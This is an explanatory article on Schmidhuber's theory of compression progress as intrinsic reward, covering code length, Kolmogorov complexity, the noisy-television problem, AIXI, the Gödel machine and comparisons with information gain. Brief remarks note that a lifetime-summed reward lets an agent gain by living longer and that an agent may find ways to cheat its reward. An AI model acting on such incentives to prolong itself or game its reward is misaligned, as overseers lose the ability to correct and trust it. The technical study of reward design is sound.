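# Compression progress as a theory of curiosity, creativity and intrinsic motivation

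## What do prediction, compression and reward have to do with one another?

Compression progress is the number of bits a learning system saves when it finds a shorter way to record data it has already seen. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, has argued since the early 1990s that this number makes a good reward for an artificial agent, and that something like it already drives people. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) offers it as a single explanation of curiosity, attention, the sense of beauty, science, art, music and jokes.

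The proposal combines information theory with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Information theory provides the measurement, because it equates predicting data well with recording the data briefly, and reinforcement learning provides a use for that measurement. Both are textbook material, but many of the arguments over the theory depend on details of one or the other.

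### A predictor is a compressor

The code length of some data is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to record it with a given compressor. The recording must be lossless, so that anyone with the code and the compressor can rebuild the data exactly.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second was produced by tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third also looks disorderly, but it contains about four times as many 0s as 1s.

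The fair coin's sequence is hard to compress because there are few short codes. Only two codes are one bit long, four are two bits long, and so on, while there are 2^10,000 sequences to tell apart. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of these sequences by more than k bits. So the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a fair coin's output is below one in a million.

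A compressor has only a few short codes, so a good one assigns them to the most likely data. An event to which the predictor gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, so an event with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. If the data follow the predictor's probabilities, no other way of assigning codes gives a shorter average length.

Take the third sequence, and suppose it holds exactly 2,000 1s and 8,000 0s. The bill depends entirely on the predictor:

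| Probability the predictor gives to a 1 | Cost of each 0 | Cost of each 1 | Code length of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10,000 bits |
| 1/5 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | about 7,219 bits |
| 4/5 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits | about 19,219 bits |

A predictor with the right bias saves more than a quarter of the bits. If the bias is reversed, the compressed data is longer than the original, because the predictor gives its short codes to the less common digit.

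A single digit can't be written in 0.32 of a bit, so arithmetic coding, a standard method, codes the whole sequence at once. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower four fifths to the digit 0 and the upper fifth to the digit 1. It keeps the part that matches the digit that occurred, then divides that part in the same proportions for the next digit. After 0, 0, 0, 1, the remaining interval runs from 0.4096 to 0.512. Its width, 0.1024, is the probability the predictor gave to those four digits together. The four bits 0111 identify a stretch wholly inside this interval, and a decoder running the same predictor can repeat the divisions to recover the digits. However long the sequence, the code's length stays within about two bits of −log2 of the sequence's total probability, which is the sum of the fractional lengths for each digit.

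Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor, by trying each possible next symbol and giving more probability to those that lengthen the code least. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) did this with gzip, the ordinary file-compression program, and used it to continue half-finished images, though the results were very noisy. They also point out that the loss engineers minimise when training a language model is the code length of the text under that model, so training a language model also trains a compressor.

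The predictor so far was given the bias, but a predictor can also learn it from the digits. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next digit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1, where s is the number of 1s among the n digits so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the rule from the assumption that every bias is equally likely at the outset. On the sequence above, the rule's estimate starts at 1/2 and drifts towards 1/5 as more digits arrive. Its total is about 7,226 bits, only seven more than for the predictor that was given the bias.

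### Why the model's own size counts

Those seven bits matter because the table's figure of 7,219 is slightly too low. A decoder needs the number 1/5 to use the 1/5 predictor, so the sender has to transmit that number as well as the data.

A two-part code explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the model. The first part describes the model, the second describes the data with the model's help, and the code length is the sum of the two. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that minimizes this sum. Vitányi and Li work through the example of a coin of unknown bias in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. The first part gives the number of 1s in the sequence, and the second identifies the sequence among all those with that many 1s. For the present example, the count takes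 about 13 bits and the choice of sequence about 7,213. The total is again 7,226 because the formula is the same as the one for Laplace's rule. A sender can use bits to describe the model up front, or let the decoder learn it and use extra bits on the data while the early predictions are poor.

Any sequence can be compressed trivially if the bits needed to describe the model aren't counted. Grünwald notes that, once a sequence is known, one can always design a code that records it as the single digit 1. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) raises the same worry about a world model that simply stores the agent's entire history. Such a model would make no errors about the past but would have found no regularity in it. When the model's bits are counted, this storage saves nothing, because the full history is still in the part of the code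 that describes the model.

Counting a model's parameters as part of the compressed size can change the result enormously. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. It reduced the text to 8.3% of its original size, while gzip reduced it to 32.3%. But the decoder also needs the parameters, which at two bytes each take up 140 times as much space as the text. Including them brings the total to 14,008.3% of the original size. The best total in the comparison, 17.7%, came from a network with 3.2 million parameters.

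Chinchilla had still learned something. A billion bytes is a small file for so large a model, and the parameters would add proportionally less to each byte of text if they were used to compress far more of it. Delétang and colleagues mention another way to measure the total, in which sender and receiver both train the same network as the data arrive, so the total includes the training program but not the parameters. As with Laplace's rule, but on a larger scale, both sides update their predictions from the data already sent. The number of bits saved therefore means little unless we know which data the compressor must cover and how its own size is counted.

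Scientific laws do well under either system. Schmidhuber's favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, a very short formula that shortens the record of every falling apple. The formula does not have to be perfect, because recording the law and the small deviations from it still takes far fewer bits than a raw list of positions. Einstein's theory saves more bits by accounting for some of the deviations.

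### The shortest program of all

How far could compression go? The most general model is a computer program, and the Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data and halts:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the idea with two thousand-digit numbers. "One thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the first, but the second is a typical random number and has no better description than its own digits.

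The definition depends a little on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The constant hardly matters for a long enough record but can outweigh everything else for a short one, which is one reason why nobody can simply calculate the "true" complexity of a melody, for example.

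No program can take arbitrary data and return the shortest program that produces it. A search may find shorter and shorter programs, but some of the untested candidates may run forever, and no general method identifies them. Each program found gives an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, but in general we can't know how close that bound is.

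Real compressors stop well short of that floor. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example. A learner that looks for statistical patterns in a limited window of recent digits will do no better than guessing, so it needs about 3.3 bits to encode each digit. But a short program generates all the digits, and a compressor that uses it needs almost no bits per digit. When the theory calls data random or regular in practice, it therefore means random or regular relative to a particular compressor.

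The same idea gives a theoretical ideal of prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed prior probabilities for sequences based on the programs that produce them. In the modern version, each program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, and the probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. Sequences with short programs therefore have high prior probability. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, but computable methods can approximate them.

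### Reward, and what happens without it

The compressors described so far only process the data they receive, whereas an infant or a scientist can act to influence which data arrive next.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment at each time step, and a part of the agent called the controller chooses an action, which may affect later observations. The agent also receives a numerical reward. Nobody tells the controller which action was correct, so its learning algorithm has to discover from the rewards alone which actions lead to the largest expected sum of future rewards.

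External reward comes from the environment and reflects a set task, such as a positive number for reaching a goal or a negative one for hitting a wall. Learning from it works well when rewards are frequent. But suppose an agent must pass through twenty rooms, each with two doors. A wrong door always leads back to the start, and the only reward lies beyond the last room. An agent that picks doors at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt earns zero, whether the agent fails in the first room or the last, so the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing one door over another.

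The agent still learns something about how the building works every time it opens a door. It lacks only a reward, and a designer can supply a substitute. The agent computes this intrinsic reward from its own learning, whereas it receives external reward for a set task. In the simplest arrangement, the controller receives the sum of the two, so it can still learn from the intrinsic reward when the external reward is zero.

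Schmidhuber's example is a baby that is neither hungry nor cold but still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue and observes the results. What it learns about its own movements will help later, when it is hungry. He uses "intrinsic" more narrowly than people usually do. The pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day counts as external, because it depends on temperature sensors outside the brain and involves no learning.

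Schmidhuber concedes that a sufficiently general reinforcement learner would discover the value of exploration, if any, without a built-in curiosity drive. But he argues that this could take an impractical amount of computation, so designers of agents with limited resources should build curiosity in from the start. His argument assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with future tasks, which is a reasonable working assumption for a baby in a cot but much less obvious as a general truth. He explicitly sets aside the cases where curiosity does harm.

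An agent could receive intrinsic reward for large prediction errors, or for information gain (a measure of how far its beliefs have shifted). Schmidhuber proposes rewarding it for bits saved. The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and done, and its compressor keeps looking for a shorter encoding of that record. When an improved compressor needs fewer bits than the old one for the same data, the controller receives the difference as intrinsic reward, and so learns to seek out observations that make further savings possible. For example, suppose an agent has watched the 10,000 flips of the biased coin with a compressor that treats the coin as fair. When the compressor discovers the bias, the record shrinks from 10,000 bits to about 7,226, and the agent receives a reward of about 2,774. More flips of the same coin will then bring almost no reward, because there is hardly anything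 left to learn about the coin. A fair coin would have brought none at all.

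## What exactly does an agent earn for compression progress?

The agent earned 2,774 bits for finding the coin's bias, the difference between two code lengths for the same record. Schmidhuber had been building curious agents since 1990, but he only developed this difference into a general framework in papers from 2006 to 2010. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) described the framework for predictors in general, and *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) restated it in terms of compression. The later papers keep the same structure and add details.

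An agent in this framework keeps its whole record, including rewards, in raw form. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" because it is the agent's only basis for knowing anything about the world. He thinks storing it all is realistic. A human life rarely lasts much longer than three billion seconds. If half of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses held six bits each, they could store about 100,000 bits for every second of that life, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution. This calculation shows that there might be room, but not that people store anything like this much. A machine can, and the reward depends on it because the agent can't test a new compressor on data it has thrown away.

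The controller tries to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of the agent's life:

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) ]

Here h(≤t) is the history up to time t, T is the time of the agent's death, and E is the expected value given that history. Each reward r combines an external and an intrinsic part, though Schmidhuber mostly sets the external part to zero to study curiosity by itself. A bit saved in the distant future counts as much as a bit saved now, so a dull stretch can be worthwhile if it leads to a bigger discovery. Most work on reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight, which Schmidhuber regards as a distortion to avoid where possible. He also points out that the sum depends on the agent's remaining lifespan, so the agent can gain by living longer.

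### One history, two compressors

The intrinsic reward at time t+1 is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

where p(t) is the compressor at time t, and C(p, h) is the cost in bits of recording history h with compressor p. The old compressor has learned only from the history up to time t, whereas the new one has also learned from the latest observation. Schmidhuber allows other ways of comparing the two costs, but subtraction is the obvious one. (The papers of 2006 and 2007 print the two costs in the opposite order in this formula, which taken literally would penalise the agent for learning. Both papers have the right order further on, so it is evidently a slip.)

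Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compressors on the same history, which means any difference in code length must come from the compressors. If the agent instead compared the old compressor's code length for the record up to yesterday with the new compressor's code length for the record up to today, the total would usually go up because today's record is longer. The agent would then lose reward just for looking at something new. An average per observation would be no better, because an agent that left a screen of white noise to sit in the dark would lower its average sharply without having learned anything.

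### What a simple pattern is worth

Suppose an agent watches a light that alternates between on and off at every step, and records 1,000 symbols. At first, its compressor gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, so the record takes 1,000 bits. Then the compressor learns to predict a switch at every step with probability 0.99. The first symbol still takes one bit, because nothing comes before it, and each of the other 999 takes −log2 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits. The record now takes about 15.5 bits, so the agent earns a reward of about 985 bits.

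| What the agent has recorded | Old code length | New code length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alternating symbols, pattern not yet learned | 1,000 bits | 15.5 bits | about 985 bits |
| 2,000 alternating symbols, confidence rising from 0.99 to 0.999 | 30 bits | 3.9 bits | about 26 bits |
| 1,000 flips of a fair coin | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The agent earns almost nothing for more data from the same source once its compressor has learned the pattern, as with the biased coin, and it earns nothing for the fair coin even at the start.

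That zero assumes the agent doesn't already expect a pattern in the coin flips. An agent that had come to expect alternation everywhere, with probability 0.99, would be wrong about half of the flips and need 6.6 bits to encode each of those. It would need about 3,330 bits for all thousand flips. Learning that the coin is random would reduce this to 1,000 and earn the agent some 2,330 bits, minus whatever it needs to tell the coin from the light. Noise can therefore reward an agent that has mistaken it for a pattern, but only once. The reward then stops, which is the theory's answer to the noisy-television problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching unlearnable randomness.

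If the agent always tests its compressors on the full record of its data, its lifetime reward is the number of bits needed to encode each piece of data with the compressor it had when that piece arrived, added up over all the data, minus the number of bits the full record takes at the end. Darkness takes few bits on arrival and noise still takes many at the end, so neither earns much. If learning goes wrong and the code length rises by 50 bits, plain subtraction gives the agent a reward of −50, and recovering those bits only cancels the loss. The agent therefore can't gain reward by forgetting a pattern and learning it again, though it may have other ways to cheat.

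### Charging for the model and for time

The figures in the table leave out the length of the compressor. If a program that predicts alternation takes up, say, 40 bits, the agent's reward from the light falls to about 945 bits. On a short record, including the program's length can eliminate the reward entirely. The pattern saves just under one bit per symbol, so it has to continue for about 42 symbols to make up for the 40 bits. Ten alternating symbols could easily be a coincidence, and an agent that adopted the new program after seeing only those ten would end up with a longer total description. Counting the program's length also removes any reward for a program that simply stores the history.

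Schmidhuber's basic cost measure includes the charge automatically:

C_l(p, h) = l(p)

Here l(p) is the length in bits of a program p that outputs the history exactly. Such a program amounts to a two-part code, since it has to contain both a model and the corrections to it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the agent models the world with a three-dimensional simulation. The length is then the number of bits that describe all the polygons and surface textures, plus the number that describe where the history departs from the simulation. Extra polygons take more bits to describe, so they shorten the program only if they remove more bits of error than they add.

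Program length takes no account of computing time, and a very short program might need a thousand years to reproduce the record. An alternative measure adds a term for the runtime τ:

C_lτ(p, h) = l(p) + log τ(p, h)

With a base-2 logarithm, halving the runtime earns one bit. An agent could therefore earn ten bits by making its compressor 1,024 times faster, even if the record did not shrink. Schmidhuber's overview page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* defines an observer's fun as the resources, both bits and time, that learning saves it in encoding the data.

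This exchange rate comes from the theory of optimal search, where it has a sound mathematical basis, but it penalizes slow programs very little. Running for a year instead of a second adds only about 25 bits to a program's penalty. On a long record, a compressor could easily save more than 25 bits by becoming that slow, and the agent would earn a reward for the change. A robot that needs to predict where a ball will land can't use such a compressor. For practical systems, Schmidhuber therefore also requires the compressor to keep up with the incoming data using a fixed number of instructions per second. The learning algorithm may be much slower, but it has to look for better compressors that stay within that limit.

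### Why the reward comes late

In 2006, Schmidhuber starts from a loop in which an agent acts, observes, learns and collects its reward in one time step, as the formula seems to allow. But the time it takes to test a compressor on the whole history grows in proportion to the history's length. An agent that tested both compressors at every step would have made about a trillion predictions by its millionth step. A programmer can pause a simulation until the calculation is finished, but a real environment would keep changing while the agent calculated.

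The appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* therefore divides the agent into two processes that run side by side. The controller's process goes through these steps once per time step:

1. Choose an action, using the history so far.
2. Record the observation that follows.
3. Collect any intrinsic reward that the compressor's process has sent, or zero if it has sent none.
4. Update the controller with a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the history and the reward.

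The compressor's process repeats a slower cycle until the agent dies:

1. Save the current compressor as p_old and the history so far as h_old.
2. Measure C(p_old, h_old).
3. Run the learning algorithm on h_old to obtain a compressor p_new, which should be better but may not be the best possible.
4. Measure C(p_new, h_old).
5. Send the controller the difference, C(p_old, h_old) − C(p_new, h_old), and start again with p_new.

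Suppose a cycle begins at step 1,000, just as the agent finishes watching the light. If each test takes 50 time steps and the learning takes 300, the reward of 985 bits arrives at step 1,400. By then the controller may have spent 400 steps feeling its way along a wall, and a naive learning algorithm would attribute the reward to the wall. The agent's observations at the wall had no effect on this reward, because the cycle used the history saved at step 1,000. They count only from the next cycle on.

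Schmidhuber concedes that the delay may put a heavy burden on the controller's learning algorithm. He suggests giving the controller an extra input that marks events such as the start of a test, so that it can connect the reward to them. The 2010 version also lets some of the controller's actions start the learning algorithm, so the controller can find out when learning is worth the time it takes. It can also choose between looking for new data and staying put to find a shorter code for the data it has. Some of that work could happen offline, during what Schmidhuber calls "sleep" phases.

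All this was a specification, not a working system. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote that, to his knowledge, no experiment had yet used a measure that retests the predictor on the entire history. In 2010 he still described the practical systems as using only parts of the history. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the full formula.

### The red and blue boxes

The reward always concerns data that the agent already has, but it can still guide the agent to places it has never visited. Schmidhuber illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an environment contains red boxes and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a generator of white noise. When the agent opens a red box, its predictor improves and the controller receives a reward. A blue box brings no reward. After a few boxes, the controller's learning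 algorithm has enough evidence to connect the reward with the colour, and from then on the controller only needs to pick a red box that is still closed.

The controller needs to predict only that the compressor will make progress on the next box, not which pattern the box contains, and this is much easier to learn. But it must avoid boxes it has already opened, since each pattern earns a reward only while it is new. In most reinforcement learning tasks, reaching the same goal twice brings the same reward twice, whereas here the value of an action depends on what the compressor already knows. When data are hard to learn, the reward for returning to them may rise at first and then fall as the compressor masters them, and a good controller has to predict that fall. For this reason, Schmidhuber wants the controller to be able to observe the compressor's current state. He notes that traditional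 reinforcement learning algorithms offer no guarantee of finding the best behaviour under such conditions.

The example favours the agent because colour perfectly predicts what it can learn, and all the red boxes are equally easy. If all the boxes were grey, the agent would still earn a reward for each pattern it found, but it would have to open boxes at random.

### The best possible curious agent

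To work out how well any controller could do at this, Schmidhuber assumes a limited compressor and a controller with no limits. The compressor has to be limited because nobody could compute the reward if compression were measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The controller must then choose the experiences from which this particular compressor, with its particular learning algorithm, will make the most progress.

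Schmidhuber gives this task to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to cover the effects of the agent's own actions. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program could describe, assigns each one a weight, and updates the weights as observations come in. It calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action up to some horizon, takes the first action of the best one, and then repeats the calculation. Hutter proved that AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided that some policy can achieve this in every environment under consideration. No policy can do this if one wrong step can be fatal and nothing in the history shows which step it is.

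An AIXI agent rewarded for compression progress would seek data that its compressor can't yet shorten but soon will. It would ignore data that the compressor already handles well, data that seem likely to stay incompressible, and regularities that take more effort to find than other available ones. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so it can only serve as a standard of comparison. Hutter also described a computable variant, but it may be slower than necessary by an enormous constant factor.

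Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes its computing time into account. It starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning program and runs a search for proofs about its own code alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, its software and the quantity to maximise, here the compression progress it can expect over its remaining lifetime. When the search finds a proof that a particular rewrite of the code is worth more than keeping the current code and searching further, the machine makes the rewrite. It can replace any part of itself this way, including the proof search. Because the proof must show that the rewrite is worth more than waiting for a better one, Schmidhuber can show that the machine never gets stuck with a change that is only locally best.

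He adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. This is true, but engineers seldom prove a change will help before making it. A machine that requires proof might run its ordinary starting program for a very long time.

### Would a universal agent need curiosity at all?

AIXI is the extreme case of a general learner that needs no built-in curiosity. Even if it received only external reward, it would explore for as long as exploring increased its expected future reward.

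Schmidhuber replies that building in curiosity saves computation. His argument depends on the constant factors that the optimality proofs leave out. In the notation of theoretical computer science, a method a trillion times slower than another counts as equally fast if that factor does not grow with the size of the problem. But a real agent executes a fixed number of instructions per second (ten trillion, in his example), so a factor that large can make the theoretically optimal method too slow to use.

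It is a good reply for agents with limited resources, as long as curiosity does them no harm. That assumption matters more than Schmidhuber's brief mention of it suggests, because the controller maximises a combination of external and intrinsic reward. If it adds the two, a saved bit is worth one unit of external reward, and somebody has to choose those units. Suppose that a meal is worth 10. The light's pattern is worth about 945, so an agent that can't have both should skip the meal to watch the light. A designer can scale the intrinsic reward down, but the theory doesn't say by how much, because Schmidhuber leaves open how to combine the two rewards.

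An ideal controller such as AIXI can't expect more external reward from maximising the sum of intrinsic and external reward than from maximising external reward alone, and it should expect less whenever the two conflict. Built-in curiosity can improve external performance only for an agent that would otherwise explore too little or in the wrong places. This probably describes most agents anyone can build, but it is a claim about particular agents and environments, so it needs to be tested by experiment. Schmidhuber points to his own systems from 1991 to 2002, in which intrinsic rewards substantially sped up the collection of external reward, though these were approximate systems that looked at only part of the history.

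## How does compression progress differ from surprise and from information gain?

Schmidhuber's 1990 system rewarded its agent for prediction errors, his 1991 system for improvements in the predictor, and his 1995 system for changes in its beliefs. He regards all three as approximations of compression progress. These rewards often lead an agent to the same places, but they can differ greatly in size for a single coin flip.

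### Why errors make a poor reward

An agent rewarded for its predictor's errors will seek out situations it predicts badly, and it can often learn from these. Schmidhuber says the 1990 system optimistically assumed that the predictor would improve whenever its error was high. This assumption fails for a television showing static, a case known as the noisy-television problem. Suppose the screen has 10,000 pixels, and each turns black or white at random in every frame. Even the best predictor can only give each color a probability of 1/2, so every frame takes 10,000 bits to encode. The agent can collect a reward of 10,000 bits per frame indefinitely without learning anything, and little else in the room will give it as much reward.

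The agent stays interested even after it has worked out that the screen is random, because its reward depends on its errors, which continue whether or not it understands them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a machine whose randomness the agent understands from the outset. The machine has a display, which shows random digits and colours with probabilities the agent already knows, and an alarm, which will ring once after an unknown delay or never. At startup the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but this turns the display off for good. Or it can skip the inspection and play with the display. It can observe the alarm either way. If surprise is the reward, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount rate, so better planning would not help.

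Schmidhuber adds that a predictor also keeps making errors when the data aren't random but follow a rule too complicated for it. For example, an encrypted message may be as unpredictable to a small neural network as static.

The 1991 system replaced errors with improvements. One neural network predicted the agent's observations, and another model learned to predict how that network would change. The controller received a reward proportional to the long-term change that this model expected. Static pushes the network's parameters one way in one frame and another way in the next, so over many frames they hardly move. The model could learn this, and the reward for static would then disappear. (A network can also change for the worse, so change is only a stand-in for improvement.)

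In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber restated the idea in terms of information theory. They rewarded the learner for information gain, the relative entropy between its beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. Information gain is never negative, and it is zero when an observation leaves the beliefs unchanged. Baldi and Itti later called it Bayesian surprise and used it to study where people look. In the alarm example, an agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine, whatever the length of the agent's finite lifetime.

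### Four values for one coin flip

In the formulas below, x is the newest observation and h is the history before it. The learner gives x the probability ρ(x) before seeing it, and would give the probability ρ′(x) to seeing x again just after learning from it. Learning from x updates the learner's belief in a hypothesis θ from w(θ) to w′(θ) and its compressor from p to p′.

| Quantity | Formula |
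|---|---|
| Prediction error, measured as surprise | −log2 ρ(x) |
| Prediction gain | log2 ρ′(x) − log2 ρ(x) |
| Information gain | Σ w′(θ) log2 [ w′(θ) / w(θ) ], summed over all θ |
| Compression progress | C(p, hx) − C(p′, hx) |

Take a learner that begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. (With a continuous range of hypotheses, an integral replaces the sum.) It has seen ten heads. By Laplace's rule, it gives heads a probability of 11/12 on the next flip, and if that flip is a head, the probability rises to 12/13. For compression progress, suppose that the compressor encodes every flip in the record with the learner's current probability, and ignore the cost of storing that probability. The four quantities for the eleventh flip are then as follows, in bits:

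| | Eleventh flip is a head | Eleventh flip is a tail |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.126 | 3.585 |
| Prediction gain | 0.010 | 0.885 |
| Information gain | 0.005 | 0.551 |
| Bits saved on all eleven flips | 0.111 | −0.270 |

The surprise of the eleventh head is the 0.126 bits the old predictor needed to encode it. Another head would now take 0.115 bits, and the difference of 0.010 bits is the prediction gain. The record contains eleven heads, and each now takes 0.010 bits less to encode, so the compression progress is eleven times the prediction gain.

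Information gain is measured as relative entropy, the number of extra bits needed to encode something drawn from one distribution with a code designed for another. Here the distributions are over biases of the coin, so the 0.005 bits measure how far the learner's opinion of the coin has moved. Schmidhuber is right that relative entropy translates immediately into a number of saved bits, but those are bits for naming a hypothesis, whereas compression progress counts bits for recording the flips.

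The tail shifts the learner's beliefs about a hundred times as much as the head did, but it makes the compression worse. Laplace's rule lowers the probability of heads from 0.917 to 0.846. Heads make up 0.909 of the record, so the old probability happens to fit it better. The learner was still right to become less sure that the coin nearly always lands heads. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) acknowledges that not all information gain is compression progress, and that neither notion completely covers the other.

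Over a long run of fair coin flips, only surprise stays high. It remains at about one bit per flip indefinitely, while the information gain from each flip falls to around 0.0007 bits by the thousandth flip.

### From prediction gain to counting

An agent that learns from images usually can't calculate its information gain, because it would have to update its beliefs over a huge set of hypotheses. It can calculate prediction gain from only two probabilities. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) introduced prediction gain as a variant of compression progress and used it to connect information gain with the simpler method of rewarding an agent for visiting situations it has rarely seen.

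Simple counting fails with images because the same image hardly ever appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues instead work out what count would explain the learner's probabilities. If it had seen x on N occasions out of n and predicted from those frequencies, ρ(x) would be N/n and ρ′(x) would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂(x) = ρ(x) (1 − ρ′(x)) / (ρ′(x) − ρ(x))

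Before the eleventh flip, heads have a pseudo-count of 11, ten from real flips and one from the uniform prior. Tails have a pseudo-count of 1, although the learner has never seen one. An image that resembles earlier images can have a high pseudo-count even if it differs from them in every pixel.

The link to information gain (IG) and prediction gain (PG) is a pair of inequalities:

IG(x) ≤ PG(x) ≤ 1/N̂(x)  and  PG(x) ≤ 1/√N̂(x)

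The bounds hold with natural logarithms for a learner that averages over a set of models, if seeing x never lowers the probability that any of those models gives to x. The coin learner meets this condition because each of its hypotheses is a fixed bias. In natural units, the eleventh head has an information gain of 0.004 and a prediction gain of 0.007, well under the bounds of 0.091 and 0.302. The tail's gains of 0.38 and 0.61 are larger fractions of their bounds, which both equal 1.

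For models that don't themselves adapt, such as the fixed biases, prediction gain equals information gain plus the relative entropy between the learner's beliefs after seeing x once and its beliefs after seeing it twice. For the eleventh head, information gain is 0.0053 bits and the relative entropy is 0.0047 bits.

Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no exploration bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon. Bellemare and colleagues conclude from this result and the bound 1/N̂ that, in environments small enough for ordinary counts, neither immediate information gain nor immediate prediction gain can provide that guarantee. They therefore use a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂, which after 100 visits is still a tenth of its value after one, whereas 1/N̂ has fallen to a hundredth. The argument applies to agents that collect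 external reward and receive a bonus for what they learn at each step, and doesn't cover what an agent could do by planning for everything it might learn over many steps.

### When information gain adds up

Planning requires a reward that an agent can add up from one step to the next, and information gain has this property only in a limited sense. If the coin learner starts afresh and sees a head, its information gain is 0.279 bits. A tail then adds 0.383 bits, for a total of about 0.66. But the relative entropy between its current and original beliefs is only 0.180 bits, less than after the head alone. The tail moved the learner's beliefs most of the way back, but the total includes both movements as gains.

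*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows that information gains add up in expectation. Before the learner knows what it will observe, its expected total gain equals the gain so far plus the expected gain from the remaining steps. This holds because the beliefs an ideal Bayesian learner might hold tomorrow, averaged by their probability, equal the beliefs it holds today. An agent can therefore use information gain as an ordinary reward when it plans ahead, but it can't add up past gains to find out how much it has learned. The running total of compression progress, by contrast, is exact in every run. It equals the number of bits needed to encode the data when it arrived minus the number needed now.

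Sun and colleagues use this result to define the value of an action a when the agent has τ steps left:

q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[ max over a′ of q_(τ−1)(hao, a′) ]

Here g(a | h) is the expected information gain from the action itself, o is the observation that follows it, and a′ is the next action. With one step left, the value is just g(a | h). Because of the second term, an agent may walk down an uninformative corridor to reach a laboratory at the end. For a fixed lifespan, choosing the action with the highest value at every step maximises the agent's expected total information gain.

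The calculation covers every combination of future actions and observations, so it soon becomes impossible. With four actions and ten possible observations, looking ten steps ahead involves about 10^16 sequences. Sun and colleagues also find that the total expected gain may have no limit. The expected information gain from T flips of one coin grows with the logarithm of T, so an immortal agent could expect infinite gain from any coin. Giving less weight to later gains makes the total finite for the coin, but not for an environment that keeps offering richer sources of information fast enough.

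Some other measures of belief change aren't additive across steps, even in expectation, and this can mislead an agent. Viteri and colleagues compare an action that reveals four unknown bits at once with another that reveals three of them in sequence and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 for the first action and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possibilities, the first action earns only 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers the second action even though it learns less from it.

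Cumulative information gain has a stronger guarantee. Viteri and colleagues call one policy better at exploring than another if its history reveals everything the other's would have, but not vice versa. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers each one possible, the better policy always has the higher cumulative information gain. The alarm machine shows why the number of worlds matters, since its delay can take infinitely many values. Over an infinite lifetime, the expected gain is two bits with or without the inspection, because an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain. Inspecting is still better exploration, because without it no finite period of silence can show that the alarm will never ring. For compression progress, Viteri and colleagues give a two-button example in which an optimal agent misses the better experiment. The example applies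 when the compressor's language and background knowledge are fixed before the set of possible worlds, and they leave open the case where the worlds are fixed first.

### Learning without new observations

Information gain compares an agent's beliefs before and after an observation, so it doesn't reward further thought about old data. An ideal Bayesian learner doesn't need such thought, because it has already drawn every conclusion its data support. Compression progress suits a learner that hasn't. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 digits of π in about 3,322 bits and a week later, with no new data, finds a 500-bit program that prints them all. Its reward for this discovery is about 2,800 bits.

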